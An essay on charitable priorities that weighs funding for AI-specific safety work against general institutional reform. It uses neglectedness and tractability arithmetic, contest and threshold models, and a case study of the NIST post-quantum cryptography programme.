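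If an adviser with a $1 million budget redirects $50 million to groups that achieve 10% more per dollar, the gain equals $5 million of ordinary donations to the field, or five times the adviser's budget. A crowded field is an advantage here because there is more money to redirect. But the adviser has to be able to tell which groups achieve more, and evidence on this is much harder to get for democracy than for malaria nets.

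Side effects also limit how much the two kinds of work can differ in value. In 2008 Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, asked staff at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) what they were working on. It was mostly mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science, and none of it seemed to him even ten times better than what clever academics were doing elsewhere. He first concluded that the institute's work wasn't so important. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), he instead concludes that the academics' work was more important than it had looked, since both groups added to the knowledge that later people would use.

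Tomasik suspects in a separate essay that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in what the next dollar achieves. The reason is that if a dollar of general reform reduces AI risk by even 2% as much as a dollar of AI-specific work, the AI-specific dollar can be at most 50 times better, whatever the funding ratio. Tomasik's range is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is still a good reason to distrust any argument that reaches a 20,000-fold difference by multiplication, though it doesn't rule out a tenfold difference.

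### People in the past would have picked the wrong target

The oldest argument for general reform is that nobody can work on a problem they can't foresee. The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave an example in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Someone in 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. Designing telephones would be a waste of time, because this person knows almost nothing about how one could work. It would be better to become a teacher, or to oppose the political and religious threats to science. Later generations would then be better able to invent the telephone and to decide whether it was a good idea.

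Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 trying to do the most good. Knowing nothing of game theory, computation or most of modern economics, the altruist would almost certainly choose the wrong specific issue to work on, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that help people compromise would still matter centuries later. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer quoted on the EA Forum, gives a similar example. An Englishman in 1500 who worries about the end of the world spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more to protect humanity by making scientific discoveries or simply by adding to the country's wealth.

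The reasoning behind all these examples is that targeted work helps only if people choose the right target. People in the past would have chosen badly, and people today would probably not do much better. General abilities, such as making good collective decisions, are useful whatever happens, so people with poor foresight should invest in those.

Ord disputes the comparison with the past. Most of the existential risk humanity now faces comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. The Englishman of 1500 had no real target to find, because people then could do very little either to end humanity or to stop an asteroid. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord 2024) reviews four of the most serious risks today: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. A person who works on one of these doesn't need to guess what someone will invent in three hundred years.

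This is a good reply, and Tomasik's own essay allows for it. Tomasik doubts that people can pick a concrete area "more than a few decades out", but accepts that anyone who could do so with decent precision would have a lot of leverage. Singularity Institute staff were worried about advanced AI in 2008, when few other people were, and so picked the right technology nearly two decades early. The claim that nobody can identify the right area in advance is therefore too strong, though their research in those years may or may not have been useful.

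The historical examples also don't all support the same priorities. Branwen (2014), in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, favours economic growth and technological progress. Tomasik leaves both off the list of safe bets because faster technology could do harm. Greaves and Tarsney can't tell whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk overall. The historical record is most impressive for growth and science, but they produced nuclear weapons and AI as well as vaccines and space programmes. For political institutions, the examples support only a plausible guess that an altruist in 1800 could have made lasting improvements.

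The case of slavery doesn't fit the argument very well either. A forum post titled *What would an entity with GiveWell's decision making process …* raises the worry that a careful charity evaluator in 1800 would have recommended better farming practices instead of the abolition of slavery, which seems more important in retrospect. Slavery was a particular evil that everyone in 1800 could see, and abolitionists fought it with a targeted campaign. So at least one of the best opportunities of that time required only people willing to work on a problem they could already see, without foresight about the distant future or a general improvement in humanity's wisdom.

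Defenders of general reform can still say that someone can know the technology without knowing how events will unfold. In the talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney says there is essentially no evidence that people can make accurate predictions more than a century ahead, and quite a lot of evidence that they predict social developments poorly even a few years ahead. Weiler and colleagues put the limit of useful forecasting at about five years. Someone who correctly predicts in 2026 that AI will be dangerous could still be wrong about which country, company or kind of system will cause the trouble.

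Poor foresight is a problem for general reformers too. A person who funds ranked ballots to reduce AI risk is predicting that the new ballots will change who wins, that the winners will govern better, and that they will still be governing better when a decision about AI comes up. People tend to get predictions about politics over many years wrong. The reformer is better placed than the AI researcher only if the reform's good effects are so varied that some will probably occur where they are needed.

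### AI policy has to go through existing governments

A more recent argument for general reform applies even if everyone knows that AI is the main danger. Parliaments still have to pass the rules, civil servants have to write the details, and courts have to enforce them. Reformers argue that if these institutions work badly, good ideas about AI will have no effect.

The broadest version of the argument is that almost everything altruists want depends on democracy. If all the major powers became repressive autocracies, outsiders could do very little about AI, poverty or factory farming. *Destabilization of the United States* (2024) applies this argument to the US, where the largest AI safety efforts are based. It treats civil conflict or authoritarian rule there as a risk factor for AI catastrophe, great-power war and pandemics. Civil conflict or authoritarian rule could also wipe out a good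 deal of the money American donors have pledged to AI safety, since much of it is in American technology shares.

The usual reply is that a precondition isn't automatically a priority. People also need food, clean water and the internet before they can do anything about AI, but that doesn't mean AI safety donors should pay for them. Food is enormously valuable, but the next dollar spent on it in a rich country does little because people there already have enough. The value of giving to defend democracy likewise depends on how much the next dollar lowers the chance of losing it. Losing democracy would have been about as disastrous ten years ago as now, so a donor who wants to move money into defending it today needs to show that the danger has grown or that there is now a cheap way to reduce it.

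*Destabilization of the United States* tries to show that the danger has grown. It cites a model in which a country has a 4% chance each year of falling into civil conflict if it is partly democratic and partly autocratic and its politics have become organised along ethnic lines. Over ten years, that adds up to about 34%. But it is doubtful that the United States belongs in that group. One index briefly put it there, while others continued to rate it a democracy, and the essay expresses doubt about the figure. It also expresses very low confidence in most of the measures it proposes. Additional money can be poorly spent on a large danger if nobody knows how to reduce it, and people make the same objection to AI safety.

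Reformers make a stronger case by explaining how the two kinds of work combine than by arguing about preconditions in general. Suppose AI policy reduces risk only if somebody designs a good rule and a government then adopts and enforces it. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a good design is 60% and the chance that the government carries it out is 10%, the policy succeeds 6% of the time. Raising the chance of a good design by ten percentage points increases that to 7%, while raising the chance that the government carries it out by ten points increases it to 12%. So when institutions are failing, improving them can be worth several times as much as improving the ideas that go into them, and the difference grows as institutions get worse.

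A government that can't hire engineers, or whose legislature can't pass a bill, is an obstacle to AI policy now. A lack of food isn't, because almost every official who deals with AI already has enough to eat. The reply about groceries therefore shows that reformers must find a problem that is actually holding AI policy back, and sometimes they can.

They also have to show that raising the 10% is about as cheap as raising the 60%, which is the harder part. A few million dollars can pay for many careful drafts of an AI law, but the same money may not noticeably change how a large government works. The argument is also weaker for technical research. If an AI company adopts a better alignment method because it makes the product more reliable, the method reduces risk without legislation. Some companies will adopt costly safety measures only when the law requires it, so technical work still depends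 on good government, but less than AI policy does.

Reformers also point to the size of government budgets. *Destabilization of the United States* describes better government as a "force-multiplier" on what a trillion-dollar government achieves. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so making that spending 0.01% more effective would be worth about the same as spending an extra $700 million. Coefficient Giving is the only AI safety donor that expects to commit more than that in 2026.

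But most of that gain would have nothing to do with AI. The largest parts of the federal budget are pensions, health care and defence. For the small American centre that tests AI models, the same improvement is worth at most $1,500 a year. That figure understates the government's influence over AI, because a law that requires testing could bind every company in the country and cost very little to pass. But a small general improvement helps with AI only if it reaches the few officials and legislators who make such decisions. Until someone shows that it would, the $700 million is mainly an estimate of benefits outside AI.

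### How much foresight does each case need?

Much of this disagreement depends on how well people can foresee the events that will matter most. Benjamin Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, gave a useful account of it in an interview with Arden Koehler, *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (2020). He starts from the idea that most actions have no lasting effect but a few moments can change the very long term. Longtermists then disagree about when those moments will come and whether anyone knows what they are.

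People who expect no unusually important moments soon are "patient" longtermists. They save money, build up a movement and do research so that later altruists can act when the time comes. People who expect the decisive moments in the next few decades are "urgent" longtermists, and they divide again. Those who think they know what the moments are favour targeted work, for instance on AI. Those who don't know favour broad work on risk factors such as conflict between great powers, because it should help with many different dangers. (In Todd's usage "broad" describes what a person knows about the future, whereas elsewhere it describes how many paths a project has to its goal.)

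Koehler objected that the broad position seems unstable, because if people don't know what the decisive moments are, perhaps they should wait until they do. Todd agreed that ignorance favours patience, but thought that someone could lack the details and still have good reason to believe that the next few decades are dangerous and that preparation would help. General institutional reform fits this position well if it works quickly, but a reform that takes forty years suits a patient longtermist better.

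Todd gave most weight to targeted work on existential risks, then to patience, and only a little to the broad view. But he also suspected that broad work was underfunded among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good with their money and careers. Many longtermists would think it reasonable to give broad work about 10% of the movement's resources, and in 2020 it seemed to get much less than a couple of percent. Ord's argument leads to the opposite conclusion because it counts the whole world's spending. That is the right total for a donor who cares about results and not who pays for them, provided that outsiders' broad work is as useful against catastrophes as the work effective altruists would fund. This is probably true of a peace charity's work but not of a general school budget.

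Todd's distinction can also show how much foresight the case for AI-specific work requires. Suppose AI-specific work and general reform are equally tractable and would do equal good if fully successful. General reform helps whatever happens, but AI-specific work helps only if its funders have correctly predicted what kind of event will be decisive. If general reform has *N* times as much money and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is better spent on AI-specific work when the chance that the funders predicted correctly is greater than 1/*N*.

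| General reform's money ÷ AI-specific money | Chance of being right that AI-specific work needs |
| --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 0.005% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |

With a ratio like Ord's, a donor could think that AI safety researchers were almost certainly preparing for the wrong thing and still fund them. With a twofold ratio, funding them makes sense only if they are more likely than not to be preparing for the right thing. The rapid growth of AI safety funding has therefore made the argument about foresight more important than it was in 2020, when the field was so small that donors could accept almost any level of doubt.

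The required chance also depends on what the donor has to foresee. It is now fairly easy to believe that AI will be one of the decisive technologies, but much harder to know what form a catastrophe would take. A researcher who studies one way AI systems might deceive their developers is betting on a specific failure, and the 50% in the last row would be very hard for that project to meet. The British AI Security Institute is making a safer bet, because its staff can test whatever model comes out next and change the tests when a new danger appears.

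A donor who trusts the first prediction but not the second can therefore fund adaptable work within the AI field instead of general reform. The case for general reform is stronger for donors who think the main uncertainty is about governments, such as whether ministers will act on a test result. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a warning, but someone else usually has to stop the release.

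## When does a small field not mean a high return?

The calculations so far have counted a small budget in a field's favour. This makes sense if the budget is small for reasons unrelated to how much good the field can do, and if each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Either assumption can be wrong. The budget may be small because better-informed donors looked at the field and turned it down, or the field may need far more money than it has before it achieves anything.

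### Fields that informed donors have turned down

Suppose a field that has received *R* dollars has achieved (*m* + *u*) × ln(*R*) of good. Here *m* + *u* is the field's merit, meaning its importance and tractability together, and a given donor can see only *m*. The next dollar then does (*m* + *u*)/*R* of good. If the donor's estimates are right on average, *u* averages zero, so the donor's best guess of the good the next dollar does is *m*/*R*. If two fields have the same *m* and one has received a tenth as much money, the next dollar seems to do ten times as much good there.

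But this guess assumes that *u* did not influence other donors. Suppose instead that they share this donor's values, know both parts of the merit, and always give where the next dollar does the most good. They will move money between the two fields until the returns are equal. If one field ends up with $1 billion and the other with $100 million, the larger one must have ten times as much merit, and the next dollar does the same amount of good in either.

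Most real cases are somewhere in between. If one field's budget is ten times another's because unseen merit and chance each account for a 3.2-fold difference, the next dollar does only 3.2 times as much good in the smaller field. Donors can also be far from well informed. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, only four appeared to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem for animals.

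A small budget is better evidence of a high return when its cause has nothing to do with the merit of the work. For example, a government that cares only about its own citizens will underfund work that mainly helps foreigners, whether that work is good or bad. A donor who cares equally about foreigners has no reason to read this part of the shortage as a sign that the work is bad. In the model, the part of the shortage predicted by this difference in values carries no information about *u*, so it raises the expected value of the next dollar as much as if other people had allocated their money at random.

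AI risk fits this description fairly well. A company that delays a release to run more tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while people everywhere benefit from the added safety, including some who haven't been born. This helps explain why the world spends so little on AI-specific work, but not why one AI safety project gets less than another. Coefficient Giving will probably provide more than half of the field's donations in 2026, and its staff want much the same things as other AI safety donors. A project they studied and rejected may well be weak, but if they never had time to look at it, its small budget is little evidence of its merit either way. A new donor would do well to find out whether they reviewed it.

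The explanation works less well for institutional reform, because most of the benefits of better government go to the citizens who pay for it. Funders may ignore a reform's effect on AI risk in the rest of the world, but if that effect is a small part of the total benefit, ignoring it can explain only a small part of the funding shortage. Other reforms lack money because the politicians who would have to pass them would lose power. Their opposition keeps donors away and also makes the reforms likely to fail. *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, gives the example of gun control in the United States, where opposition is so strong that a donor can rule out the whole problem without studying each proposal. Neglect is therefore a better sign of opportunity when nobody has got round to a reform, such as fixing a hiring rule, than when most legislators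 oppose it, as with some voting reforms.

### Fields too small to use the next dollar

In some very small fields, the first money goes mostly to start-up costs. *A cause can be too neglected* discusses three animal welfare problems that seemingly nobody was working on: fish sold as bait, fish bred to stock lakes, and rodents fed to pet snakes. Anyone who takes up one of these has to build the knowledge from nothing, run an organisation staffed entirely by beginners, and raise money from people who have never heard of the problem. A donor who supports a suicide hotline avoids all of this, because existing groups know how to run one. The post treats start-up costs as only a minor argument against new causes, since the early work also shows whether a cause is promising.

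Start-up costs can still decide whether a particular donor should enter a field. Suppose a new field needs $5 million of hiring and training before it produces anything. A donor with $1 million and no partners would achieve nothing there, even though the field scores extremely well on neglectedness. A donor with $20 million could pay the start-up costs and have $15 million left for useful work, but would achieve nothing by splitting the money equally among five such fields. A commenter on the post therefore suggested measuring neglectedness by how much the donor's whole contribution would expand the field, rather than by the effect of one extra dollar.

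A small field sometimes has no organisations to fund. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* studied adaptation to extreme heat and gave up on it as an area for donations because no organisation seemed to be working on it. More money might eventually create such organisations, but the commenter doubted that the returns would be logarithmic.

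AI safety was close to this stage in 2014, when it had two organisations, but it isn't now. In an essay on the limits of neglectedness, Feng suggests that technical areas such as AI safety may lack qualified researchers more than money. That is hard to reconcile with the expected thousands of new fellowship graduates, many of whom won't find jobs in the field. Experienced people who can lead a team or judge a grant application are probably scarcer than junior researchers. General reform has start-up costs too, but a campaign to improve hiring can usually recruit people who have already worked in government.

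A large field can also have rising returns. Feng describes a common pattern in which returns start low, rise as people in the field learn and build shared infrastructure, and eventually fall. Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar produced only about 7% of the world's electricity. Further investment lowers costs and justifies building storage and better grids, which in turn make more solar power worthwhile. Feng concludes that a donor who favours less crowded technologies, such as geothermal power, could miss some of the largest gains.

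Solar power is a good example of rising returns, but the case for donating to it is weaker. Most of the money in solar comes from investors who expect a profit, and they may well have funded whatever a donor adds. Feng's other examples include AI safety laws, which work better as more places adopt them. No investor profits from getting another country to adopt a testing standard, so donations for that work are less likely to replace money that would have come anyway.

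### Elections, laws and other thresholds

Political work often has a threshold. A ballot measure that gets 49% of the vote fails, and votes beyond a majority don't change the result. If a campaign knew exactly how everyone else would vote, only the vote that completed the majority would matter.

Campaigns don't know this, so each extra vote has some chance of being decisive. That chance depends heavily on how close the result is likely to be. The table assumes that the final vote follows a normal distribution around the forecast, with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

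| Forecast support | Chance of passing | Forecast after gaining one point | New chance of passing | Increase in the chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41% | 0.13% | 42% | 0.38% | 0.25 points |
| 49.5% | 43.4% | 50.5% | 56.6% | 13.2 points |
| 58% | 99.62% | 59% | 99.87% | 0.25 points |

One extra point of support raises the chance of passing about 50 times as much in the close contest as in the other two. So a tiny campaign for an unpopular reform may be neglected and still be a poor use of a small donation. If a larger donor could move forecast support from 41% to 50%, the chance of passing would rise by nearly 50 points, or more than five for each point of support. The campaign might then be an excellent use of the whole sum, even though the first dollar would do almost nothing.

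Some work outside politics is also useful only when it is finished. Suppose a programme to eradicate a disease needs $100 million and achieves nothing with less. A donor with $5 million should prefer a programme that already has $95 million to an equally valuable one that has nothing, which is the opposite of what the neglectedness rule implies. Donors can reduce the risk of an unfinished project by pledging money on condition that others fund the rest. They should also avoid small grants to many such projects, because several half-finished programmes are worth less than one finished one.

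This reversal depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is, but the derivation of logarithmic returns assumes that nobody knows. That assumption is reasonable for alignment research. An almost correct method for controlling a very capable system might be no better than none, but nobody knows how much work a correct one would take, so the expected gain from each extra dollar can still fall as spending grows. Supporters of a ballot measure have a much better idea of where their threshold is.

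There is also some disagreement about whether returns fall in practice. The EA Forum's entry on *diminishing returns* reports that Michael Dickens, who writes about how to choose charities, sees no detectable fall in returns to work on existential risk or animal advocacy. If returns are constant, the recent growth in AI safety donations hasn't reduced the value of the next dollar. But in a field where nobody can measure the output, doubling research money could halve the return without anyone noticing.

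Estimates of returns can also depend on how people measure progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so returns seem to have fallen steeply when progress is measured in doublings. But each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors per year. For AI risk, the natural measure is the fraction of the risk that work removes, but there is no data on this to compare with the number of researchers.

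In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2020) points out that returns curves differ between problems in scale as well as shape. Ten million dollars might fund nearly all the useful work on one hiring rule but only the start of a programme of alignment experiments.

### Can tractability outweigh a difference in funding?

Kwa argues that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability if returns are logarithmic. This is partly a reply to people who use tractability to dismiss large differences in importance. In Kwa's example, Amy thinks one problem is 300 times as important as another, and Bernard agrees but says it might be 100 times less tractable. Bernard's is a strong claim, because it implies that the less important problem is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a workable approach to the more important one.

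Ord's argument for targeted work holds if tractability differs by at most a hundredfold. If general work has 20,000 times as much money and the two kinds of work are equally important, targeted work is still 200 times better at the margin even when general work is 100 times as tractable. But the gap in money between AI-specific work and the parts of institutional reform that a donor might fund is only about twofold to tenfold, so a difference in tractability well inside Kwa's range could reverse that comparison.

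There is some weak evidence that alignment is hard. One commenter on Kwa's article estimated that researchers had spent about 100,000 hours on the problem without reaching a consensus on a solution, assuming 20 people working 20 hours a week for five years. The 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 would work that many hours in about a month. If the earlier work had little chance of solving the problem, its failure shouldn't much change estimates of how hard the problem is.

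Two commenters in the same discussion disagreed about how low an estimate can reasonably go. Suppose a secondary school student has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One commenter thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, because the student might find a trick. The other thought a lower figure was reasonable if the student had tried every available method and couldn't learn new ones. AI researchers are in a better position than that student because they can learn new methods and share them. A reformer who keeps losing the same vote in the same legislature may be more like the student.

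Kwa's range also assumes that the work helps on average, which may not be true of policy work. Another commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient Giving, as saying that almost all the AI governance projects he had looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If possible harms and benefits are also about equal in size, such a project has an expected value near zero, however neglected it is. The remark was about individual projects rather than the field as a whole, so a donor who can pick out the good ones may still do well.

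People who doubt the value of neglectedness also object that it unfairly penalises wide problems. Creating robust global governance takes far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, so a billion dollars should use up the good opportunities in global governance more slowly. This is right, but the three-factor formula can allow for it. Suppose ten equally valuable government reforms each have $10 million. Together they have ten times the budget and ten times the importance of one reform, so the next dollar does as much good as it would for one reform alone. The formula penalises the wider field only if someone counts all ten budgets but the benefits of only one reform.

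The opposite mistake makes wide problems look too good. Suppose a charity that can vaccinate 100 people redefines its problem to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom it can't reach. Its importance rises about a thousandfold, and the budget stays the same because nobody is working in the war zone. Tractability falls about a thousandfold too, because the next dollar still vaccinates the same people. But if the charity uses Kwa's range to argue that tractability can't have fallen more than a hundredfold, the problem's score rises tenfold.

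People on either side of the AI comparison can define the problem too broadly. Someone could define the AI problem as ensuring that humanity uses the resources of distant galaxies well, or the institutional problem as making every powerful organisation wise. It is safer to count only the part of the problem that the proposed work could solve with unlimited money. Technical alignment research, for example, probably couldn't remove all the risk from rogue AI systems, however well funded it was, because somebody might still choose not to use the safe methods.

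### When opponents spend money too

Neglectedness is especially misleading when money on one side cancels money on the other. In a simple model of a contest, a side that spends *x* against opponents who spend *y* has an *x*/(*x* + *y*) chance of winning. One more dollar from that side adds *y*/(*x* + *y*)² to its chance.

If each side has $1 billion, each side's chance is 50% and grows at a rate of 1/(1 + 1)² = 0.25 per billion dollars it adds. If a side with $0.1 billion faces opponents with $1 billion, its chance is about 9%, but it grows at 1/(0.1 + 1)² = 0.83 per billion. These rates apply only to small additions, so the table shows the effect of adding $1 million.

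| Supporters' money | Opponents' money | Chance of winning | Gain from another $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% | 0.025 points |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 9.1% | 0.083 points |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 1.0% | 0.098 points |
| $100 million | $100 million | 50% | 0.25 points |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 90.9% | 0.008 points |

When opponents have $1 billion, an extra dollar does 3.3 times as much good for supporters with $100 million as for supporters with $1 billion. Counting only the supporters' money would predict a tenfold difference, and counting all the money in the contest would predict a 1.8-fold difference. Cutting the supporters' money further, to $10 million, raises the return only slightly. When the supporters have very little money, the gain per dollar is close to 1/*y*, where *y* is the opponents' money, so the return depends almost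 entirely on how much the opponents have.

The model makes a strong assumption about how sharply money decides the result. If the chance of winning is instead *x*²/(*x*² + *y*²), the richer side has a bigger advantage. The next dollar then raises the chance of winning at a rate of 0.5 per billion in the even contest and only about 0.2 per billion for the side with a tenth of its opponents' money, so the even contest becomes the better place to give. A donor therefore needs evidence that small amounts of money can win in that kind of contest before funding an underdog.

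Opponents may also respond by spending more. In the original model, a side with $1 billion whose opponents also have $1 billion gains nothing from a new dollar if they match it. A side with $100 million facing $1 billion keeps about 90% of the gain it would have had without a response if its opponents match each new dollar, but gains nothing if they add ten dollars for each of its own.

A donor to partisan reform, such as a change to voting rules that would help one party, should expect the other party's donors to respond. If both sides keep adding money, they can spend a great deal without changing the odds, and both might do better to give the money to something they agree on. Under the contest formula, a reform with hardly any opponents is almost certain to win, so if it still hasn't passed, something other than the opponents' money is holding it back. Perhaps nobody has drafted the bill,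 or no minister has time for it, and a small amount of well-chosen work could do more than a large campaign.

AI regulation can resemble the partisan case when companies oppose it. They have profits at stake and can quickly spend more, which may wipe out any gain a bill's supporters make. The $1.85 billion that donors expect to commit to AI-specific work in 2026 therefore doesn't show how crowded a fight over a particular law is, because most of it is for other work and it excludes opponents' spending. A testing rule that companies are willing to accept could be a better target than a stricter one they would spend heavily to defeat, if the weaker rule still prevents a good part of the harm.

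### Counting one fact three times

Even with good figures, people can give neglectedness too much weight by also counting it under importance and tractability. If AI safety has a tenth as much money as another field, it gets a factor of ten for neglectedness. An evaluator might then triple its importance because the problem remains dangerous when so few people have worked on it, and triple its tractability because the same lack of work has left many easy projects undone. Multiplying these factors gives a ninetyfold difference in the result, although the difference in money is only tenfold.

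Evaluators can also underrate a crowded field by counting the crowding more than once. An evaluator might mark down a democracy programme because it has a lot of money, then again because much of the problem seems solved, and again because the easy work is done. To avoid this, the evaluator can ask how important each problem would be if nobody were working on it, and how tractable it is compared with problems that get the same amount of money. The evaluator then counts neglectedness only once, provided they treat both fields the same way.

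Work to improve institutional decision-making can also look more neglected than it is. Only a few people describe it as their job, but auditors, management trainers and reform-minded officials do it too, so an evaluator who counts the benefits of everyone's work must also count everyone's budget.

### Estimating the next dollar directly

A donor can avoid some of these problems by estimating what a particular grant would do, without first measuring the whole problem or everyone else's spending. According to the thesis chapter *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, John Halstead, a researcher who has criticised the three-factor method, regards neglectedness as one of the things that determine tractability. Political opposition and the need for coordination are others. A donor who already knows how much a grant would achieve doesn't need to score neglectedness separately.

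The economist Lant Pritchett made an estimate of this kind for research on economic growth. If the world has 40,000 economists who each cost $150,000 a year, fifty years of economics costs about $300 billion. Spending the same money on an anti-poverty programme that returned about $1.72 per dollar would produce $516 billion. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion of extra output. If all those economists raised the chance of that change by four percentage points, the expected gain was $560 billion, more than the anti-poverty programme would produce.

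The calculation depends on the four points, which are a guess, but it needs no figure for the total size of world poverty or for how neglected economics is. It also gives an average over fifty years of work, whereas a donor today needs to know what one more economist would add. A direct estimate is still uncertain, but it makes it easier to see which guess matters most.

For technical AI safety, a donor could list what the field produced last year, estimate what it was worth, and then estimate how much less a second group of the same size would add. For a hiring reform, the donor would estimate the chance that the bill passes with and without the grant, then the number of useful specialists the bill would bring into government. These estimates are harder to make for research that may not pay off for years. The three-factor formula can still help when nobody has a specific project in mind.

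The thesis chapter still uses the formula for quick comparisons. It recommends discarding problems that are clearly hopeless, tiny or about to be solved by others, then making rough estimates for the best available solutions to the rest, and finally calculating the value of particular solutions in detail. On this view, the claim that AI deserves priority over institutional reform means that the best AI projects identified so far do more good per dollar than the best reforms identified so far. One unusually good hiring campaign could therefore change the ranking, even if the budgets of both fields stayed the same.

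## How should a reform that also helps with AI be credited?

A programme can lower AI risk even if its founders had a different worry. In April 2015 NIST, the American standards agency, held a workshop on protecting data against quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Nobody had built one large enough to break the encryption that protects card payments, tax records and software updates, but someone eventually might. In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for replacements. It received 82 proposals and, after three rounds of public testing, chose four to turn into standards, according to the White House budget office's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024). NIST published the first three standards in 2024.

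On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while separately testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, which use different mathematics, so both companies brought forward a switch they had already planned and now expect to finish it in the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies had backed a faster move to the new standards on 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On 3 December, NIST (2026) cited advances in both AI and quantum computing as reasons to hurry.

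The new standards may not stay safe from AI. On 30 November Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns against confusing these results with the unpublished weaknesses in older encryption. NIST remains confident in its standards, but Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there couldn't be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all the replacements too.

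The programme's AI benefit is the harm prevented by starting before the AI companies reported the weaknesses. NIST took nearly eight years to get from its first request to finished standards. If it had waited for those reports, people would have had to rely on flawed encryption for longer, though AI might have sped up the search for a replacement. Protection against quantum computers is a co-benefit. If the donor's aim is to prevent catastrophe, so is most protection against AI-assisted crime, such as card theft, though preventing an attack on a power grid might count towards that aim.

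A donor in 2016 couldn't have given the programme full credit for this, because nobody knew that AI would find the weaknesses first. If the chance looked like 5%, the donor should have counted 5% of the benefit. Still, the result was only partly luck. OMB's report says that the new algorithms had to resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones, and AI running on ordinary computers is one way to attack them. People notice this programme because it turned out to be useful, and other preparations may have done nothing for AI, so one success is weak evidence about how often general work helps.

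A donor who values all the benefits of a reform can add them up without deciding which cause deserves the credit. But to compare the total with the value of AI-specific work, the donor needs to measure both in the same unit. A convenient unit is the value of removing all risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Measuring the AI share

Ord's idea of a risk factor is a good place to start. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), he imagines a button that rules out war between great powers for the next century, and asks how much it would lower total existential risk. He guesses about a tenth. Given his estimate of one in six for the total, that is about 1.7 percentage points, more than all the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. The EA Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* also defines a security factor, which lowers the chance of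 catastrophe. Ord suggests that better education could be one.

The button measures a factor's whole contribution to the risk. Donors can rarely remove a factor completely, so the definition also includes the rate at which risk changes with the factor. Let *P(x)* be the chance of catastrophe when the factor is at level *x*, and let *x₀* be its level today. The factor's whole contribution is *P(x₀)* − *P(0)*, and the rate is the derivative *P′(x₀)*.

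The AI share uses the same button but looks only at AI risk. It is the fraction of AI catastrophe risk that would disappear if a given institutional problem were fully solved:

AI share = (AI risk now − AI risk with the problem solved) ÷ AI risk now

If the risk is 10% now and would be 8% with excellent institutions, their AI share is 0.2.

Ord's guesses imply an upper limit on the AI share of great-power war. He puts AI risk at one in ten, based on a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. If ending great-power war removed 1.7 percentage points of risk, all of it from AI, the AI share would be 0.17. Some of the reduction would presumably come from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so the share should be lower.

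The AI share is harder to estimate for reforms to a voting system or civil service. Greaves and Tarsney are more confident about the direction of such indirect effects than about their size. A particular reform could even raise the risk from AI. Faster government purchasing, for example, could help a regulator buy testing equipment, but it could also help an army put unreliable AI weapons into service. An estimate of the AI share should therefore allow for negative values.

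AI shares can also overlap. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a company is reckless and the government fails to stop it. Fixing either problem would prevent the catastrophe, so each has an AI share of 1. A donor who added the two shares would count the same catastrophe twice. Ord says that risk factors in general needn't add up to the total risk, and that removing one can make removing another less valuable.

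Ord also thinks the idea is dangerous, because almost anything people value could count as a security factor. He worries that people who care about existential risk will drift into generic work that everyone already supports, and give up the advantage of concentrating on neglected risks. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, adds that people might talk themselves into believing that the work they already wanted to do lowers existential risk. Estimating an AI share gives some protection against this, since reformers have to say how much risk their reform would remove, and others can dispute the figure.

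### When does general reform win?

Let *V* be the value of removing all AI catastrophe risk, *s* the AI share of general reform, and *c* its co-benefits as a multiple of *V*. Fully successful AI-specific work is worth *V*, and fully successful reform is worth (*s* + *c*)*V*. Suppose AI-specific work has *A* dollars, reform has *G* dollars, returns are logarithmic, and both have tractability *t*. The next dollar then does

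- *tV* ÷ *A* of good in AI-specific work
- *t*(*s* + *c*)*V* ÷ *G* of good in general reform

The second amount is larger when

*s* + *c* > *G* ÷ *A*

So reform wins if its AI share plus its co-benefits is greater than the ratio of its spending to AI-specific spending.

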